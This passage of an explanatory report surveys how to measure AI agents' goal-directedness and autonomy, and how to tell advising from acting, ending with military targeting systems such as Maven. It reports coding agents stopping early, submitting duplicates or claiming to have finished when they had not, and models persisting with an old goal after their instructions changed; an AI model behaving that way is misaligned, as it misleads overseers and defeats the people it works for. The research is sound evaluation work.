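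A mouse that always avoids cheese also scores 0.69 on this measure, because the model that always takes the worst option predicts its movements perfectly. Easier goals produce lower scores. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four, and the score for reaching it fell even though the agent behaved optimally each time. Many ways of moving about would hit a large target, so hitting it is weaker evidence of trying. The score can also be misleadingly low if the assessor tests the wrong goal, and meaninglessly high if the "goal" is the system's own output. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way perfectly pursues the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes.

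The measure does not exclude thermostats either, since one that always switches correctly would get the full score of 0.69 for a two-way choice. The scores also do not distinguish a goal from a habit when both always lead to the same behaviour. If depot A is always the fastest, "fastest delivery" and "always depot A" get the same score. To distinguish them, the assessor has to close the road to depot A, which means using the causal test again.

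### Ability and the use of it

When a system fails to reach a goal, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate these. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as a fraction:

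goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choice gives 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring would allow 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16 cm. It scores 0.5 because it achieved half of the possible gain over random choice. A less skilled model that could reach only 16 cm scores 1 for the same towers, because it built them as tall as its skill allowed.

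The experiments took place in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading carried random error, so a good estimate required several. In one task, the model had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In another, it was given the heights and had to work out the most equal pair of towers. A third task also required it to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia occasionally interrupted it. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the heights were unknown. The researchers also tested each ability separately, then simulated how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task if it used them fully.

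In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both appeared to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, then took one per block and built a poor tower. GPT-4o was excellent at building a specified tower but no better than its rivals when it also had to plan the tower, so it scored lower than they did on how fully it used its abilities.

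The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the experiments measured something stable. Urging a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it. The results depend heavily on the assumption that a model performs as well as it can on the small subtasks. If it also underperforms there, the researchers underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

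Assessors should test an agent on the individual steps of a task as well as on the whole task. A planning agent that reads intelligence reports carefully in a demonstration may skim them when reading is the first of twelve steps.

### What 2026 studies found

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) put newer models through a harder version of these tests. Each model managed a simulated investment fund for 15 steps with the goal of maximising profit. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, to make the goal minimising emissions. They did not announce the change, and the model could still see its own record of pursuing profit. This tests whether the agent follows its current goal or continues its earlier behaviour. GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version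 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons at length before answering mostly switched.

The same study shows that the result depends heavily on what the agent has just read, so tests that start every trial with an empty history would miss these effects. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal through 30 steps of messages pressing it to abandon that goal. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed, several continued to stray, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In another version, most models recognised the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but never sold the wrong ones.

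Persistence is another sign of goal pursuit. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of items from software projects, and a separate program checked that each item was valid and new. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items. At 100 items, they completed only three of nine tasks in each condition. Agents in the study stopped early, submitted duplicates or said they had finished when they hadn't.

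In one setup, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 16.7% of collection tasks with an ordinary controller, the part of the scaffold that carries out the model's actions. It succeeded on 77.8% with a controller that tracked submitted items and prevented the agent from stopping early. The model was the same, so the improvement came from the scaffold. A buyer should therefore test goal pursuit on the complete product.

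Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes to a target square. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping start and target, made no significant difference, so the model had not just learned to favour one direction. It also fetched a key whenever a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from games in its training data.

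They also trained a decoder to reconstruct a rough map of where the model placed itself and the target, using the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this decoded map. Many failures therefore looked like sensible moves by an agent with a poor map. This evidence is only suggestive, because the maps were blurry and simple attempts to alter the internal activity did not reliably change the model's moves. But the distinction matters for repairs. A drone that flies to the wrong village because its map is out of date needs a new map, and retraining its objectives would not prevent similar errors.

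### Goals from people and goals of its own

In all of these experiments, researchers gave the model its goal. Bent's definition covers goals "whether externally specified or internally generated". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form objectives as well as to understand and achieve them. Read strictly, that would exclude an agent that only carries out orders. Bent's broader wording is safer for a security assessment, because an attack on a power grid does the same damage whether a person or the system chose the goal.

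Agents already form goals in a limited sense. The procurement agent decided to extract the dates from two scanned contracts, but only because the official's request required it. A goal that nobody asked for is a harder case. Researchers call a system autotelic if it can define its own goals, though people still set the limits. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that invents its own tasks but is still constrained by its design and its system prompt, even when that prompt is as vague as an instruction to maximise its creative impact.

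Models left without a task show habitual patterns of behaviour more than goals of their own. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports patterns that differed between models across 18 runs. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep itself running after the session. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) compared models with 175 people in a potion-making game. Players chose which of six potions to attempt and worked out the recipes by trial and error. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it or performed surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model varied little. A staff that lets a model choose its priorities should therefore expect a narrower range of choices than its officers would make.

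Training may also give a model preferences its developers did not intend. When researchers repeatedly ask models to choose between two outcomes, the answers form consistent rankings, and some models' rankings place the lives of certain nationalities above others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences also drive behaviour. They first worked out seven models' rankings, which correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and promised that a win would fund an outcome the model ranked either high or low. Other models judged the texts without knowing which promise accompanied each one.

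On these tasks, the models did not write detectably better when an outcome they appeared to prefer was at stake. Texts written for that outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. By contrast, telling the model that the competition was important and that it had to perform well produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, seem to find the opposite. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to choose the tasks they rated higher and did them better. But models may rate a coding exercise higher than counting to a billion, and do it better, simply because they are good at coding. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the reward, which is the stronger test of whether a preference motivates work. In both studies,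 stated preferences predicted which option a model picked.

Decision-support systems only pick options. A tool that ranks villages for aid, or targets for attack, makes choices similar to the forced choices in which the unintended preferences first appeared. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' advice on donations reflected their preferences. An assessor should therefore swap the nationalities in otherwise identical cases and check whether the ranking changes, even if the tool shows no sign of pursuing a goal of its own.

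### Whether goal pursuit amounts to agency

Some critics think a system could pass every test so far and still lack agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, criticize AI researchers for keeping only Wooldridge and Jennings's weak definition of an agent, then reducing even that to autonomy and goal-directedness. They would require that a system act on its own beliefs and desires, that its actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and that an observer can explain those actions by those internal states. They built a simple simulated agent that meets these conditions, with explicit beliefs about where the reward lies in a T-shaped maze and explicit preferences about what it will find there.

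*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the dispute to vocabulary. In software engineering, "agent" is a technical term, whereas philosophers use "agency" for the capacity to act, and argue about intentions and whether mental states cause a person's actions. Bent uses "agenticness" for the technical property to set the philosophical one aside.

The critics are right that passing a behavioural test doesn't show that a system has intentions, and nobody should blame a coding agent as they would a colleague. But their criteria would work badly as a threshold for oversight. Wilson and colleagues hold that an action performed on another's behalf is not fully autonomous, which would count against almost every agent now on sale, since each works for a principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. The demand for explainability is a worse problem, because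 a targeting agent built on an opaque neural network might get around every obstacle and still fall outside the definition if nobody could explain its choices. A defence ministry that used the definition to decide which systems to review would exempt the ones it understood least.

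## Rating how autonomous a system is and what it can affect

To decide how closely people need to watch an agent, an assessor has to rate how far it can act without a person and how much it can affect. Testing for goal pursuit is not enough, because an agent that sorts holiday photographs and one that runs a power station can both pass every such test.

Engineers have produced many scales for rating autonomy, and the same level can mean different things on different scales, so a rating is useful only with the name of its scale. On the best-known scale, a level 5 system acts only after a person approves, while on a popular newer one, the user of a level 5 system can only switch it off.

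### One ladder or four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues summarise it in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026). At level 1, the person makes and carries out every decision. At level 10, the computer acts fully autonomously and decides whether to inform the person.

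At levels 2 and 3, the computer offers options, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level 7 it acts and always reports afterwards. At level 8 it reports only when asked, and at level 9 only if it decides the person should be told.

The ladder mostly measures who chooses and who acts. Suppose a tax office has a program that reads two million returns and passes 3,000 of them to inspectors, who choose which ones to audit. The program ranks near the bottom of the ladder because it only offers options. But the inspectors never see the other 1,997,000 returns, so in practice the program rules out an audit for those people.

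In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four stages separately. The table applies these stages to the tax program and to the first section's stock-control rule, which orders more goods when stock runs low.

| Stage | Tax-screening program | Stock-control rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: reads every return | Low: reads one stock figure |
| Analysing it | High: estimates which returns look wrong | Low: compares the figure with a fixed level |
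| Choosing an action | Low: inspectors pick from its list | High: a formula sets the order |
| Carrying it out | None | High: sends the order |

The ladder puts the stock-control rule far above the tax program, while the four ratings show where to look for mistakes in each. An auditor should check a sample of the returns the tax program discarded, and the orders the stock-control rule sent. The four stages suit decision support better than the ladder does, because systems that describe a situation or predict events do nearly all their work in the first two stages, which the ladder hardly measures.

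Neither scheme covers who sets the system's tasks. Hasan and colleagues rate a system by whether it may carry out a task, split the task into parts, start new tasks, and change who works with whom. When they match their levels to the ladder, a system that only executes tasks people give it falls at levels 5 to 6, and one that also starts its own tasks falls at 6 to 7, so level 6 could describe either. They also treat autonomy as depending on the situation, so the same agent might work freely on a prototype but need approval in a regulated product.

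### Levels named for the user's role

Kevin Feng and colleagues built a scale for the Knight First Amendment Institute that rates autonomy by what the user does while the agent works. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement.

They illustrate each level using the same agent, with the same model and tools, and the same request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

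| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | Plans and runs the whole project |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan and takes over any part |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which areas to explore | Comments and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over |
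| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision confirmed | Approves or refuses |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the logs or switches the agent off |

Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse because the agent asks the user questions at both. At level 3 it asks what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it has already picked a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

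A buyer can apply this scale by looking at a product's controls, without access to the model. But the level doesn't measure how much damage an agent could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background with only a calculator. It is highly autonomous but can do almost nothing. A level 2 agent with access to a payroll could do far more harm.

They also propose a way to measure the level. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it does. This procedure fits their own definition poorly, because an unreliable agent needs a lot of help to pass and so gets a low level, even if its owner leaves it running unattended. It is safer to set the level from the agent's permissions and use the assisted runs to find out how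 much help it needs.

### Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on four scales that each run from 0 to 5.

**Autonomy** has levels adapted from those for self-driving cars. At A.0, the system depends entirely on its principal, the person or body it works for. At A.2, it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it needs no help in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it never needs help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its abilities limited.

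**Goal complexity** ranges from simple goals, such as turning off a light, to complex ones, such as setting a country's interest rate. At GC.1, the agent pursues a single goal directly. At GC.3 it breaks a goal into subgoals, at GC.4 it has to balance and order many subgoals, and at GC.5 it can also generate its own goals without limit.

**Generality** runs from one task, such as a single game (G.1), to every cognitive task that people can do (G.5).

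**Efficacy** combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent acts on objects directly, and the results may be irreversible.

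| Environment | Observation only | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

For the columns, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a possible measure called empowerment, a number from 0 to 1 for how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Values below about a third would count as constrained, and values above about two thirds as comprehensive. The measure would miss some serious actions that barely affect the agent's later inputs, such as a ruinous payment it receives no further information about.

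The four scores together make up an "agentic profile". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published these profiles for a Go-playing program, a chatbot, a language model with tools and a self-driving car:

| Scale | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
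| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude are equally autonomous, but AlphaGo can only affect a board game. Waymo drives without human control in most situations and has to balance safety, speed and comfort, but driving is its only task.

Some of these scores could easily have been different. AlphaGo gets E.1 because the rules of Go limit it to affecting the result of a game, but its complete mastery of a simulated world might suggest comprehensive control, which is E.3. ChatGPT-3.5 gets GC.3, the level for breaking goals into subgoals, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacked the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex goals. It makes sense to have two people score a system separately and then compare their reasons.

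ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't act, but it gets E.2 because its answers influence what people think and decide. By the same reasoning, the tax-screening program should get at least E.2, even though a decision-support system that can't act might seem to be "observation only", which scores 0 everywhere.

### A financial adviser with and without permission to trade

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. Suppose both run on the same model. When a client asks the first for advice, it reads the market news, studies the client's holdings and recommends a trade. The client then decides whether to place the order.

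In the second version, the developer adds a tool that sends orders to a broker. The model now watches the market all day. It can trade up to $10,000 at a time without asking and needs the client's approval for anything larger. The published definitions give roughly these ratings:

| Scale | Recommends trades | Executes trades |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-level ladder | 4 | 7 for small trades, 5 for large ones |
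| Gathering information | High | High |
| Analysing it | High | High |
| Choosing an action | Medium | High |
| Carrying it out | None | High |
| User's role | 1, operator | 4, approver |
| Autonomy | A.2 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.2 | E.3 or E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.3 | GC.3 |
| Generality | G.2 | G.2 |

The model's knowledge of shares has not changed, so its goal complexity and generality stay the same. They could rise if the client also gave it harder work, such as spreading a large order over a day to avoid moving the price. Only the ratings for choosing, acting, autonomy and efficacy change.

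### Where the scales break down

The levels are ranks, so averaging them is a mistake. The definitions don't make the step from G.2 to G.3 the same size as the step from E.2 to E.3. Waymo's four published scores average 3.5, and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools average 3.25. Renumbering the six levels of generality as 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 would keep their order but raise Claude's average to 4, above Waymo's.

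The efficacy matrix has the same weakness. If "constrained" and "simulated" both count as 1, each score above zero equals the row number plus the column number minus one. Total control of a simulation therefore scores the same as a slight effect on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scores heuristics, and say that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

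*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and classifies it by its highest score, to keep an average from hiding a serious risk. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension, medium-risk if its highest score is 2, and low-risk if every score is 1. The framework also includes an average score, but it never changes the result.

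Setting a system's tier by its highest score is cautious, but it hides differences among the systems in the top tier. Permission to execute transactions raises the financial adviser's score for "action authority" from 1 to 3. If the adviser already reads regulated bank records, however, its 3 for data sensitivity puts it in the highest tier before it can trade, so gaining access to the client's money doesn't change its tier. The tier can determine how thorough a review should be, but the reviewers still need the separate scores.

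The matrix's three environments also leave out software interfaces, through which most language-model agents act by sending messages to other programs. When the adviser buys shares, the environment isn't simulated, because the broker won't reset the trade. It isn't mediated, because no person has to interpret the order or pass it on, and it isn't physical, because the adviser handles no objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet as acting mainly in a mediated environment, which puts a bank transfer in the same row as written advice, though they also gave it some capacity to shape the world more directly through such interfaces.

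To choose a row, raters can ask what the interface controls and whether a person must approve the system's actions. A message might update a test database or open a valve at a waterworks. If the effect is real and lasting and nobody has to approve it, the physical row is the better guide, so the trading adviser rates E.4.

The mediated row also overlaps with the autonomy scale, because both depend on what people do. If the adviser starts making large trades without the client's approval, its autonomy rises and those trades no longer belong in the mediated row. An assessor who added the scores would count the same change twice.

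A new permission can change an agent's scores, so a profile needs a date and a list of the settings it covers. Feng and colleagues propose certifying an agent's maximum autonomy and requiring the developer to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment change.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a recent change to the company's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each action by default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans instead sent each action to an automatic classifier, which blocks those it flags as dangerous. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A customer who had rated Claude Code in July would have needed to rate it again, even with the same model.

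### How much autonomy people grant

Usage data shows how much autonomy people actually grant a system, which may differ from what its developer expected when choosing the default settings. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from just under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so growing trust and more ambitious projects probably explain part of it.

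People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the agent work. That is roughly a move from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level ladder.

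The company's August figures suggest that step-by-step approval had become rare. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or let shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, run without approval. Users approved 97% of the requests they did see, though that doesn't show whether they read them. Many users still steered the work at the planning stage, where they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. An organisation that rates Claude Code from its manual could be wrong about a quarter of its own sessions, so it should check its logs.

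Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built themselves. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, partly because nobody can approve each of hundreds of steps. This drop is worrying if mistakes on complex tasks also do the most harm.

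Anthropic also had Claude rate the actions for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These are averages of ranks too, so only the broad contrast is meaningful. Claude made all these classifications from limited context, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake, so the share of irreversible actions would probably differ in a ministry.

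### Task length as a measure of goal complexity

METR's time horizons measure how hard a task agents can complete, so they fit better on the scale for goal complexity, where Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest human task length as a rough measure. People often cite horizons as evidence of how autonomous agents have become, but METR rejects this reading. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a horizon doesn't show how long an agent works. It also doesn't show how freely anyone lets the agent act.

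To estimate a horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is one half. Success rates can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer therefore can't tell from the horizon which group a particular job will fall into.

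The estimates became much less precise as the horizons grew. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that METR had too few long tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026).

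The November update added longer tasks, and the latest estimate of the best models' time horizon is about 40 hours, or a working week. The trend is more reliable than any single figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour estimate could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours.

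Horizons also look much shorter inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates came from converting other benchmark scores to METR's scale, which may explain some of the gap. Still, gaps this large are a good reason to base the goal-complexity score on trials with the organisation's own work.

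Those trials need repeating. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports, they will grow about tenfold in a year. If a supplier updates the model during a one-year contract, the customer could end up with an agent that can pursue much more complex goals than the one it tested, under permissions nobody has reviewed.

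## Deciding whether a system advises or acts

A system advises if a person has to act on its output before anything outside the software changes, and it acts if its output can cause such a change without that person. The financial adviser went from advising to acting when it gained a tool for sending orders to a broker, although its model stayed the same.

A system can be both decision support and agentic AI, because "decision support" describes what happens to the system's output and "agentic" describes how the system produces it. The Pentagon's newest targeting software is probably both.

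### Five questions about a system

An assessor can classify most systems as advising or acting by asking who starts the process, whether the steps are fixed in advance, where the output goes, whether the system keeps working between requests, and what it may do without approval.

It is usually easy to find out whether a person or the system starts the process, but this can mislead as a test of whether the system is an agent. Many decision-support systems wait for a query, while an agent may begin work when new data arrive. Simple software can also start itself. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors. Palantir claims it can notify users automatically when the data meet a condition they have set. Sending an alert without being asked does not by itself make a system an agent, since a smoke alarm does the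 same.

To check whether the steps are fixed, the assessor can give the system two versions of a job and compare the logs. Suppose a headquarters asks for the best route for a fuel convoy, once with the main bridge open and once with it destroyed. A fixed tool uses the same map, weather feed and threat report both times, and only its answer changes. With the bridge destroyed, an agent might look up the depth of the river or check which engineering units have pontoons. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice of sources as one of the main reasons agents are hard to test.

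A system that plans a convoy's route is advising if the route appears on a planner's screen and the planner still has to issue the order, but it is acting if it sends the route straight to the drivers' tablets. The distinction is harder to draw when the output goes into a shared database. A "hostile" label on a vehicle is advice while only analysts read it, but it becomes an action if a drone's tracking software uses the label to start following the vehicle. The assessor therefore has to find out which other programs use the output.

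A system that keeps working between requests is harder to supervise because people see only some of what it does, and it may also change. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that stores what it has learned is not the same system a week after it was tested, even if nobody has announced an update. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that hold less well for agents, including that behaviour is repeatable and that test evidence stays current.

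The question about approval needs the most careful wording. CSIS recommends that defence agencies record what each system can start by itself and what needs a person's consent. The record should also show whether that consent covers one case or a whole class of cases. If a commander agrees on Monday that the software may redirect any drone within 50 km of an alert, and the software moves one on Tuesday, it acts without approval for that specific move. Autonomous weapons rely on the same kind of blanket consent.

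### Four kinds of system

The answers about steps, output and approval are enough to classify a system. They show whether it follows a fixed procedure or chooses its own steps, and whether it advises or acts.

| | The output is advice | The output is an action |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed procedure** | A fixed analysis tool, such as a program that estimates how far a bomb's blast would reach | A landmine, which explodes under a set weight |
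| **Self-chosen steps** | An options-only agent, which searches intelligence files as it sees fit and drafts three plans for a commander | An agent that plans and acts, such as a drone that receives a goal, works out how to attack and does so |

An options-only agent acts in a narrow sense, because it opens files and runs searches. These actions make it an agent, but they change nothing in the world, and people receive only the finished plans. If the same agent could delete a file, send a message or move a camera, it would belong in the right-hand column for that function.

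The columns show whether a person has a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm. The rows show how well past tests predict what the system will do next. A landmine is predictable but still kills people it was not meant to kill. An agent that only offers options can't kill anyone by itself, but nobody can list beforehand everything it will read or leave out. A single scale from "tool" to "agent" is therefore a poor guide to danger.

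A system labelled "decision support" may do more than advise. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET study of ammunition resupply and air sorties, defines an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) by six functions: it takes in data, generates insights, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its information with other users, and connects directly to other systems. By this definition, software that transmits an order to fire is still decision support, provided a person approves the order first.

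That is a reasonable use of the term, because the person decides the particular case. But the system is already connected to the weapon's crew, so an armed force that wanted it to act alone would only have to remove the approval. When a vendor describes a product as decision support, the assessor should ask whether it lacks the means to act or only lacks permission.

### How decision support and autonomous weapons differ

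The most detailed comparison of autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) is Blanchard and Bruun's June 2025 report, funded by the foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. It concerns the table's columns, since autonomous weapons carry out targeting decisions in the execution phase, while AI-DSS help people make those decisions in several phases.

Armed forces want autonomous weapons so they can attack in places where jamming cuts communications or where commanders would not risk a crew. They want AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) to help staff who have more data than they can read. Some AI-DSS work very close to the attack itself. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system, for example, reportedly uses mobile-phone data to alert operators when a chosen person is at a given location.

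An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. When an AI-DSS makes the same mistake, the civilian appears on a screen or a list, and harm follows only if someone believes the output and acts on it.

Autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) call for different precautions. For autonomous weapons, Blanchard and Bruun describe limits on the types of target and on the area and length of the operation, and ways for a supervisor to stop an attack. For AI-DSS, they focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. Being able to shut the system down would do little to help a headquarters that has already accepted a false identification. Wood and colleagues also say precautions should differ by type of system, and they warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another.

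Having a commander review the software's output is weak protection against omissions, however. The commander can reject a false target, but may not notice if the software fails to show a school next to a real one. Blanchard and Bruun recognise that missing information about civilians can distort a commander's judgement of an attack, and that automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the danger.

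The same system can also advise or act depending on how it is used. A Patriot missile battery goes from advising to acting when its operators switch it from manual to auto-fire mode. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically since the 1980s if operators switch that function on. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's role can depend on its configuration, the rules of engagement and its commander's orders, as well as its design. They recommend examining the conditions under which the system plays each role, its connections to weapons, and the points at which someone has to authorise it to go further.

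Their comparison doesn't separate fixed tools from agents. Under it, a program that ranks targets by a set formula and an agent that decides which intelligence to consult are both AI-DSS, and any harm from either is indirect. This matters more now than it did in June 2025, because a year later the Pentagon announced a targeting system built from agents.

### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for targeting, and more is publicly known about how it works than about most such systems. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a congressional subcommittee that analysts had typically spent sixteen-hour days watching such footage. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became its main contractor. The Pentagon's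 Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Cameron Stanley heads, now runs Maven.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how the platform works from public demonstrations, a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. A strike goes roughly like this:

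1. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video, and mark possible targets with a yellow box.
2. Analysts check the labels.
3. A user selects a target. The software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them, and the user compares how long each would take, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs.
4. The user picks one and orders the strike.
5. The software passes the order on. For Army artillery, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report, it sends the target's details and the order to fire to the right unit once a person has approved them.
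6. The user watches the result through the same screen.

In the first three steps, Maven is an analysis tool that works in the same order for every target, although the models it uses to recognise vehicles are complex. At step 5, the software carries out a decision that a person has just made. On the public record, this part of Maven is decision support, but it is connected directly to the guns.

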